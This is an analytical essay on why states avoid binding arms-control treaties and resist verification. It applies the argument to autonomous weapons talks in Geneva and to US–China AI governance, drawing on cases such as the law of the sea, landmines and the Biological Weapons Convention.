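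The verb probably mattered less than the other words that delegates gave up. In 2019 a Russian-sponsored resolution of the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. The Geneva mandate, however, does not call for a convention or a protocol, and it no longer mentions prohibitions. Over the next two years the expert group will draft an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be that of a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, though any state can block that too.

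Russia and the United States therefore kept their vetoes but didn't get everything they wanted. The United States had proposed five more years of expert work towards an instrument that would be non-binding from the start, but it accepted two years, with the question of legal force left open. Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying that the path to a binding agreement "is still open; it's not closed".

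The Convention has no inspectorate, and none of the drafts Løvold describes would have created one. The proposed protocol would have been binding but unverified, like the Biological Weapons Convention, so fear of foreign inspectors cannot be the whole reason Russia and the United States resisted it.

### Positions in Geneva

Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) lists seven countries that proposed opening treaty negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Three are European, but European countries have disagreed on the issue. In earlier rounds, France and Germany favoured a middle course of prohibiting weapons that operate wholly outside human control and regulating the rest. Britain has long argued that existing law is enough.

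Israel opposed binding commitments, as did the United States and Russia, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Israel also declined to sign the voluntary statement in The Hague, so the prospect of a legal obligation does not fully explain its reluctance.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It has since defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour in ways their users do not expect. Few armed forces would want such weapons, so China could join a ban on them and give up very little. The campaigners blame Russia, the United States, Israel and India for obstruction, but not China. That may be because China was willing to negotiate, or only because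 other governments had already obstructed the talks.

The United States set out its position in a working paper dated 4 November, fifteen days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. At the previous review conference in 2021, under Biden, the American delegation had also said it preferred a non-binding text, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. No published first-hand evidence shows that American delegates cited the Trump–Xi discussion when they declined a binding mandate. Neither Løvold nor the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times mentions it, though a delegate could have raised it in a closed session.

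### Would voluntary rules be better?

The main American argument is that the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already applies. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. According to Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, the working paper also argues that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify it. The paper disputes that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and argues that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

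Treaty supporters mostly accept that existing law applies to AI weapons. Norway's state secretary Eivind Vad Petersson conceded in 2024 that the field was not an "empty room", but said states needed a new instrument to clarify how existing law governs these weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* (2024). The law specifies which results a commander must avoid, but not how much the commander must know about where and when a weapon will strike before switching it on. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, argues that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not.

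Definitions are a more serious difficulty. Some air-defence systems have been able to fire automatically for decades, and software that suggests targets to a human operator is different from a weapon that attacks without approval. A broad definition of autonomous weapons may outlaw equipment that states already rely on, while one as narrow as China's would affect almost nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues that more than a decade of expert discussion has clarified the core issues, which is optimistic given how much delegates still disputed in September. But states usually settle definitions by negotiating, so disagreement over them is a weak reason for refusing to begin negotiations.

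The argument about speed is less persuasive because the United States asked for five more years and had declined the voluntary principles in A Coruña nine months earlier. The point about civilian safety counts against a total ban, but not against a binding agreement that permits the safer uses.

Washington has a stronger argument about who would take part. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW without the countries that oppose one, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 after CCW talks failed to produce a ban. They have enough support to do this, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October 2026, according to Anews. But the United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine ban treaty, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, many of the most advanced systems would be unregulated.

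## Why do states make pledges and refuse to be bound?

American diplomats in Geneva gave the reasons their government chose to publish, which may not be the actual reasons for its policy. Outsiders can rarely observe a government's motives directly. But different motives should lead to different actions, so a government's record gives some evidence of its motives.

When a government makes a promise that other states have less reason to rely on, they offer less in return. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman therefore finds it puzzling that governments so often leave legally binding terms, dispute settlement and monitoring out of their agreements. Presumably they gain something by doing so. A government may want to keep its freedom to decide, or may not yet know which rule it wants. It may expect its legislature to block a treaty, or want to protect a lead over its rivals. It may also be promising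 only what it already planned to do.

### Three thousand American agreements

Governments routinely use non-binding agreements, sometimes for very serious matters. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis with one. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) give the fullest count of American practice in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, for which they built two databases covering roughly three decades. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, mostly from the White House and the State Department. The other holds more than 2,400 formal agreements, which often look like treaties and may have exit clauses, but which the parties did not intend to be legally binding.

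No central register of these agreements existed, so Bradley and colleagues searched agency websites, filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments that were slow to respond. They then coded the texts by subject, wording and type of commitment, and interviewed officials about why they had chosen a non-binding form.

Of the formal agreements, 57% dealt with cooperation between regulators and 53% with exchanging information (many did both). In Bradley and colleagues' collection, non-binding agreements were beginning to outnumber binding ones by 2016, the last year for which they could compare the two. They also found that officials often ignore the drafting conventions meant to distinguish the two. "Shall" appears in 45% of the formal agreements and in 31% of those that expressly disclaim legal force, so its use is weak evidence that a government meant to bind itself.

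The collection is incomplete. The Defense Department identified about 6,000 documents that might answer the researchers' request but had released only several hundred. Older records are harder to find, which would exaggerate the growth over time. But nearly all the officials interviewed said their agencies were relying more on non-binding agreements.

A bigger difficulty is that the databases contain only agreements that governments made, so they omit treaties that officials considered and dropped. Most of the agreements also cover matters such as tobacco smuggling or research on energy-efficient buildings, where each side can stop cooperating if the other does, and neither loses much. A state that slowed its AI development while a rival secretly did not could lose far more.

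### Freedom and uncertainty

A treaty takes some decisions away from a government, especially if a court or agency interprets the rules. Scholars call this a sovereignty cost. It tends to be highest in matters close to national security.

If sovereignty is the main concern, a government should object more strongly the more authority a text gives to outsiders. It might accept a binding agreement that it can interpret for itself and easily leave. It might also oppose an international body that cannot make rules, if it expects the body to gain that power later.

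A government may also be willing to be bound in principle but not know which rule would serve it. A limit on training compute, for example, could become useless if developers learned to build equally capable models with much less. A non-binding text lets governments try a rule and revise it. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that her agency preferred non-binding agreements because Congress might cut its funding. Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that when a state breaks a treaty, the damage to its reputation does not compensate the other parties. If both sides think they may have to break a rule one day, they may therefore prefer a promise that would damage their reputations less if broken.

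Governments can also be uncertain about each other. A Justice Department official described non-binding antitrust agreements as "trust-building exercises". His division tended to use them with countries such as China, India and Russia, and might move to a binding agreement once the relationship had developed.

But negotiators can also deal with uncertainty inside a treaty by including an expiry date, regular reviews or a quick way to adjust its limits. A government held back mainly by uncertainty should be interested in these terms and become more willing to be bound as the facts become clearer. If it keeps refusing for decades after that, uncertainty is probably not the reason.

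### Sixty-seven senators

*The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) points out that the US Constitution sets out only one process for making international agreements. The president may make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president almost always needs votes from the opposition.

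Presidents have found ways to avoid this. Congress can authorise or approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, and the president can conclude some agreements alone, though most scholars think this power covers only a narrow range of subjects. Both kinds bind the United States under international law. Non-binding agreements are easier still, because the president can make them on almost any subject without asking Congress.

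Bradley and colleagues report that Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush's about 12 and Barack Obama's about five. Donald Trump's sent five in total in its first three and a half years, and Joe Biden's had sent three by the end of 2022. In 2015 a congressional committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty. He replied that passing one had "become physically impossible".

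Kerry had an interest in saying so, since the deal's opponents wanted a vote. Part of the decline in treaties may also have come from presidents wanting fewer binding agreements of any kind. Binding executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama, even though most of them did not need the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

The need for Senate approval may explain particular American decisions, but it cannot explain why the use of non-binding agreements is growing in so many other countries. If the Senate were the obstacle, American negotiators should seek a binding text, or at least say they would like one, and then give it up because they lack the votes. Countries with easier procedures should also be readier to join treaties, but the evidence counts against this second prediction. Most of the foreign experts and officials whom Bradley and colleagues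 surveyed, in more than a dozen countries, reported growing use of non-binding agreements. Canada makes hundreds a year, and in Mexico they account for 70% of the agreements that the foreign ministry reviews.

### Protecting a lead, and promising little

A common limit restricts the leading state more than the others, because it was going to go further. Informal arrangements also suit powerful states. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power, and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, notes that scholars have mostly explained informal bodies by how well they solve problems of cooperation, which leaves out who benefits from the informality. Koremenos (2014) cites Jacob Cogan's argument that informal agreements give authority to powerful states when a formal text could not openly admit that states are unequal.

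On this account, the leader should prefer loose commitments while its rivals press for binding ones. Something like this happened in the talks behind the US–Russian arms reduction treaty that took effect in 2003. Bush first proposed a non-binding agreement, but Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed. The Senate also wanted a treaty, so it isn't always the obstacle to one.

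The prediction has an exception, though. A leader may be glad to sign a treaty that stops everyone where they are, since that preserves its lead. Its willingness to sign depends on whether the proposed rule would shrink the gap or freeze it.

A government may also sign a pledge because it already plans to do what the pledge requires. It gets some credit for cooperating, and because the pledge is non-binding, it can still change its plans. If this explanation is right, the text would closely match existing policy, officials would not need new laws or money to carry it out, and the government would drop the pledge when the policy changed. The explanation is difficult to test because nobody can see what the government would have done without the pledge. It also does little to explain why a government would refuse to promise more than it already plans to do.

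### The law of the sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea governs navigation, coastal waters, fishing and the seabed. Ronald Reagan's administration voted against it, chiefly because of its rules for mining the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. American companies were among the few with the technology to mine there. A new International Seabed Authority would have controlled the mining, limited production and required companies to share their technology. Amendments could have bound the United States without its consent.

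Reagan liked most of the rest of the convention. On 10 March 1983 he declared that the United States would act in line with its balance of interests on traditional uses of the oceans, such as navigation and overflight. The United States would respect other countries' rights in the waters off their coasts as long as those countries respected American rights there. The same day, he claimed an exclusive economic zone of 200 nautical miles, as the convention allows.

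The United States has good reason to follow these rules, because its navy depends on free passage through other countries' straits and coastal waters. Successive administrations have accepted that many of the rules are customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention. Reagan's declaration was therefore in effect more than a political promise, but the United States had stayed out of the Authority and the convention's compulsory dispute settlement.

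In 1994 a supplementary agreement met most of Reagan's objections. It removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Clinton sent the convention to the Senate that year, and Bush and Obama later supported it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted. By July 2012, 34 senators had said they opposed it.

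The reasons differed by period. In 1982 the administration was protecting an advantage in mining and objecting to an international authority, and it is hard to say which mattered more. From 1994 to 2016 the presidents wanted to join, so the Senate was the immediate obstacle. Sovereignty still mattered, because the senators who objected were largely worried about it, including the Authority's powers and the payments it would collect. The two-thirds rule let a minority with those worries decide national policy.

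Uncertainty about how the rules work does not explain this case well, since governments have had more than forty years to observe them. The idea that states promise what they would do anyway fits the navigation rules very well. Reagan's promise never covered deep-sea mining, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for it under a 1980 American law, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction.

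### Landmines by memorandum

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. By November 2026 it had 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). During the negotiations the Clinton administration asked for exceptions, above all for the defence of South Korea. Other governments refused, and the United States has never joined. Presidents have instead limited American mines through national policy, which any president can change.

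| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Obama | No production or acquisition; use only on the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Production and use anywhere, if the mines self-destruct and deactivate |
| 2022 | Biden | Return to Obama's approach |
| 2025 | Trump | End of Biden's limits; use of self-destructing mines anywhere |

Landmine Monitor's *United States* (2020) describes the first two of these policies. Obama's limits did little to constrain the armed forces at the time. According to Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path*, his administration disclosed that U.S. forces had used only one anti-personnel munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. He also kept an exception for Korea, the only place where commanders thought they might need such mines.

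When Biden restored the limits, Germany, Norway, Spain and Switzerland praised him at a meeting of the treaty's parties, as the Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* reports. The United States thus earned some diplomatic credit without joining the treaty. In November 2024, Biden made an exception to his own policy to give anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and he approved a second batch twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.

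Secretary Pete Hegseth set the present policy on 2 December 2025 in a memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He cancelled Biden's rules and issued interim ones that took effect immediately and have no express geographic limits. Senior regional commanders can authorise mines in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances". Every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it.

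Hegseth ordered a review within 90 days, and the interim rules apply until he signs a new policy. None appears to have been published. In April, Human Rights Watch's Washington director asked him what the current policy was (*Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran*, 2026). She cited images suggesting that American forces had scattered anti-vehicle mines near villages in Iran in March. The Ottawa Convention does not ban anti-vehicle mines, but the system that scatters them can also scatter anti-personnel mines.

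Countries that had joined the convention found it harder to change policy. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Ukraine, at war with Russia, said in July 2025 that it would suspend the convention. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the other parties replied that the convention does not allow suspension, and a country at war cannot withdraw either. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has used new anti-personnel mines anyway, in violation of the convention. Other governments could see from this that a binding treaty might limit their options when their security suddenly worsens.

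The Senate doesn't explain this case well, because no president has ever asked it to approve the Ottawa Convention. In 1999 it did approve a different binding agreement on mines, the amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts anti-personnel mines without banning them. For example, mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must be detectable and must self-destruct. The United States already had such mines, while many poorer armies did not.

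American governments have therefore accepted binding rules on mines, but not a rule that took away a weapon they thought they might need. This supports the explanations that states want to keep their freedom to decide, that they want to protect a military advantage, and that they promise what they would do anyway. The case cannot separate the last two, because a rule that lets a country keep its better mines is also easy for it to follow. Uncertainty is again an unconvincing explanation, because armies have known for decades what landmines do.

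### Which reasons fit the American and Chinese records on AI?

Sovereignty explains much of what the Trump administration has done on AI. The administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration but opposed the UN panel, a standing international body, even though neither would have stopped an American company from building anything.

A wish to protect the American lead would lead to some of the same decisions. The United States has less influence in a UN body than in a bilateral deal, and global limits would fall hardest on the country with the most advanced companies. But the lead cannot be the whole explanation. American companies were also ahead under Biden, whose administration sponsored a UN resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's convention. Policy changed because a new president had different views about international institutions. Neither president, however, has offered to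 be bound on model capabilities or national defence, which the convention does not cover. On those subjects, the evidence is not enough to tell whether the United States wants to protect its lead or to avoid being bound at all.

The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties explains little about Trump's policy. His administration has rejected arrangements that need no Senate vote, and it does not claim to want a treaty that senators would block. The rule could still influence policy without leaving evidence if officials never propose agreements they expect the Senate to reject. It would matter much more to a future president who did want a treaty.

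China's leaders face no obstacle like the US Senate's veto over treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and the Communist Party controls it. China still hasn't offered to limit its most capable models, so removing the Senate's veto would not be enough to produce an agreement between the two countries.

China's proposals for international institutions would mainly widen access to AI rather than constrain the United States. This does not fit the theory that leading states resist binding rules while their rivals seek them. Countries that could not yet mine the seabed made a similar demand when they sought technology transfer in the original seabed rules. A cap on frontier models might slow American companies, but it could also keep China in second place and interfere with its plans for rapid adoption. One would expect China's position from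 a country trying to catch up, but also from one that simply dislikes being constrained.

Uncertainty is a more plausible reason to refuse a binding treaty on AI than on mines or the sea. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, and Bessent proposed model testing as the first subject for the US–China dialogue. It is sensible to exchange methods before agreeing on limits. Yet neither government has proposed a short-term treaty with limits that experts can adjust, which would suit this uncertainty. In Geneva, the United States asked for more years of expert work on autonomous weapons but already wanted the result to be non-binding, which looks more like a settled preference than a wish to learn first.

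The two governments have mostly promised things close to what they would have done anyway. The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons is one example, and China already required security assessments for public AI services when it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Such promises require little change, so they do little to explain why the same governments refuse stronger ones.

Suppose China proposed a two-year agreement with the United States that limited a few dangerous kinds of training run, set up no international body and let either side leave at short notice. The president might be able to conclude it with simple majorities in Congress instead of two-thirds of the Senate. Such an agreement would answer most objections about sovereignty, uncertainty and the difficulty of winning Senate approval. If Washington still refused, the most likely remaining reasons would be that it wanted to keep its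 lead or did not trust China to comply.

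## Why do states resist verification?

A government that distrusts a rival could ask to inspect the rival's laboratories and data centres. If inspectors would catch cheating quickly, neither side would need to trust the other. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why states avoid arms control treaties. An explanation must also show why states refuse inspections, even when they intend to comply.

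*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states resist verification mainly because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone with enough access to a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### How the trade-off works

Coe and Vaynman imagine two states in a dispute, one of which could build a new weapon in secret. The other tries to find out whether it is, and can respond by building its own weapons, imposing sanctions or attacking. Both would save money if the first state agreed not to arm and the second rewarded it for keeping its word.

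The first state will keep the agreement if the expected loss from cheating is at least as great as the temptation to cheat. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the total benefit of having an agreement. λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. W is what the state could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, V is what it would get if the other side caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the effort. δ discounts future gains. Better monitoring raises the left-hand side. If the weapon is quick to build or would greatly shift the balance of power, the state is more tempted to build it secretly, so the monitoring has to be better.

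Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to deter cheating. When they are not, a state has to let inspectors in or hand over information. The more its rival learns, the better the rival would do in a war or an arms race. Past some point, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, and the inspected state knows this. An agreement is possible only if the least openness that deters cheating is still safe for the inspected state.

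Coe and Vaynman's model implies that two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. If one state cheated under perfect monitoring, the other would find out at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave it no worse off. This result depends on some optimistic assumptions, including that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, which real governments often misjudge.

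### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq misled the United States in this way. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security.

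In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the weapons inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces and similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this inference contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Limits on armies and air forces were harder to check, because conscription gave countries large reserves of trained men and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspections could have worked, since the Allies had inspected Germany closely after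 the First World War, and both Britain and France thought they had learned what they needed to know.

France wanted inspections in any general agreement on land and air forces, but Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it saw British stocks.

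The INF Treaty negotiations are a better test because both governments changed their minds while the weapons stayed much the same. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. They then proposed inspecting only one missile production plant, using a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

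Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very large arms races, but it may not have caused all of that spending, and the figure doesn't measure how often it blocks agreements elsewhere. The INF case also has a political explanation, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West.

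Other scholars put politics first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises the argument of Vaynman's later book, that changes of leadership and social unrest can create openings for arms control. Gorbachev's arrival fits that argument, but he still needed an inspection scheme that his military would accept.

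### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference using two features of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. One is how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart. This depends on the technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access.

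The other feature is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to learn about much more than the weapon in question.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
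| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology: the "dead zone" |

Nuclear technology shows why both features matter. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But states usually keep nuclear plants separate from their other military and industrial sites, so an inspector there learns little about the rest of the armed forces. When West Germany considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but did not mention wider military risks.

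Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies, splitting some into periods because their features changed, which made 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States agreed on arms control for only one of these, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves, and some of their choices involved judgement.

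Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, and conclude that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can help plan them for an army. An observer might have to examine the model itself to find out what it is for, and its owner can often change its use with new instructions or a little extra training. AI is also spreading through armed forces and civilian industries. A developer that opened its systems to foreign inspectors could give away methods it had spent billions of dollars on, and might also reveal something about its military customers.

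That claim is too strong for their evidence. AI is not one of their 24 technologies, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, so their forecast extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. The answer also depends on what an agreement would limit. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to tell military systems from civilian ones, but a cap on the largest training runs would not, because it would apply regardless of a model's purpose. Such runs need large data centres that use a lot of electricity, so in this respect they resemble uranium enrichment more than biology.

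If states capped all large training runs, however, they would give up some medical and commercial uses of AI. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could similarly have made limits on motorised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost the civilian ones too. A general cap would also do little to reduce exposure, since the data centres would still hold companies' models and customers' data.

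Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on how they will behave with such technologies rather than on what they may possess. A government can observe a cyberattack without inspecting anyone's computers. But, as they acknowledge, it can respond only after the attack has done its damage.

### The trade-off in numbers

The author's own small model illustrates how exposure and punishment interact. It is much cruder than Coe and Vaynman's, and its units are arbitrary.

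Suppose two states are considering an agreement. A state that cheats gains g. Inspectors detect cheating with probability p, and a state they catch loses L. Complying is at least as good as cheating only if p is at least g/L. But inspections that good also expose secrets worth v(p). Mutual restraint is worth B to each state, so neither will sign if v(p) is more than B.

Suppose each state gains g = 2 by cheating, loses L = 10 if caught, and values mutual restraint at B = 3. Suppose also that inspections with a probability p of catching a cheat expose secrets worth 20p. To deter cheating, p must be at least 2/10, or 0.2. At that level, inspections expose secrets worth 4, which is more than restraint is worth, so both states refuse them even though each would like the other to show restraint.

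| Case | Detection needed | Cost of exposure | Value of restraint | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.20 | 4.0 | 3 | No |
| Exposure halved to 10p | 0.20 | 2.0 | 3 | Yes |
| Penalty raised to 15 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 3 | Yes, narrowly |
| Penalty cut to 5 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 3 | No |

Halving the exposure makes a deal possible, and inspectors of AI might do this with tools that confirm how much compute a data centre used without showing what it computed. The third row uses the same inspection methods as the first but has a heavier penalty. A state that expects a heavier penalty needs less watching, so inspectors can look less closely and expose less. If exposure does harm c for each unit of p, the condition for a deal is cg/L ≤ B, so doubling the penalty helps as much as halving the exposure. Making a promise legally binding might be one way to raise the penalty.

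In the last row, a state that gets caught faces a penalty only half the time. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting other states over violations to protect the arms control process. If rivals expect this, they will discount the threatened penalty, and inspections will have to be more intrusive to compensate.

The model also takes the value of restraint as given. A government that thought restraint on AI was worth 1 instead of 3 would refuse every deal in the table, no matter how much the inspections improved.

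### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when states ban a dead-zone technology without solving the inspection problem. It began with President Richard Nixon's announcement on 25 November 1969 that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and the armed forces had destroyed their stocks by 1973.

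Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking other countries to do so first, and he gave up little. Officials had reviewed the weapons and found them slow and unpredictable, and the United States could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons also gave poorer countries a cheap way to threaten mass killing, so the United States had a reason to discourage everyone from developing them.

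Nixon also supported a British proposal for a treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Parties may not develop, produce or keep biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The rule depends on purpose because a laboratory may need live anthrax to test a vaccine. An inspector who finds anthrax there therefore hasn't necessarily found a violation.

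The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and American officials doubted that inspections would work. Because the American officials also thought a country would gain little by cheating, they would accept almost no chance of detecting it. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. When Russia asked the Council in 2022 to investigate its claim that the United States was doing weapons work in Ukraine, only China voted with it.

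The Soviet leadership valued the weapons much more. After signing the convention, it greatly expanded its secret programme and placed much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly developed drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

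That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open sites to one another. Western teams visited Russian civilian institutes, and Russian teams visited American facilities, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. But the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. Russia may have been hiding weapons work or protecting other military secrets and, as in Iraq, a refusal to admit inspectors was consistent with either explanation.

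### Why did the United States reject the protocol?

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a complete draft of about 200 pages. Governments would have had to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities, such as high-containment laboratories. A new international organisation would have visited some of these at random after giving notice. It could also have investigated a suspicious facility at short notice if another party requested it and the organisation's governing council agreed. Under "managed access", the host could have covered equipment or restricted where visitors went.

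On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention and that no amendment would fix it. His government argued that inspectors would rarely catch a violator, since a small laboratory can do weapons work with ordinary equipment. It also said that visits would endanger biodefence secrets and confidential business information, and that the protocol could weaken controls on exports of biological equipment. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and the parties then settled for annual meetings that did not negotiate anything binding.

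Supporters of the protocol, who included most European governments, replied that they wanted to make cheating riskier and had never promised certainty. A government with an illegal laboratory would have to either declare it and risk a visit, or hide it and risk being caught with an undeclared site. Supporters also argued that managed access would protect companies, as it already did when inspectors visited American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. And they complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the inspections and then rejected them as too weak.

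Supporters could also point to some success in Iraq. UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Saddam's son-in-law defected a few weeks later, and Coe and Vaynman credit his defection with exposing most of the programme. But those inspectors had sweeping powers over a defeated country, and the protocol would have given its inspectors far fewer.

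The same inspections can be both too weak to find weapons and too intrusive for American companies, although critics thought this contradictory. A visitor could learn a valuable manufacturing method in one afternoon and still miss a small batch of germs in another building. In the first row of the table above, the burden of inspections already outweighs the benefit of restraint when they have only a one-in-five chance of catching a cheat.

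Outsiders could not easily judge whether the protocol would have done that much harm, because only the American government knew what it had to lose. In September 2001 journalists revealed that its agencies had secretly copied a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small germ production plant from commercial equipment. Officials described both projects as defensive. Keeping inspectors away could have protected legitimate secrets, such as the weaknesses the projects were meant to identify, but it could also have spared the government the embarrassment of a finding that the projects came close to breaking the convention.

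Governments still object to verification on behalf of industry. Prior (2026) writes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that they have resisted creating an inspection body because they fear exposing the commercial data of drug and biotechnology companies. The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 parties but still relies almost entirely on their good faith and voluntary reporting.

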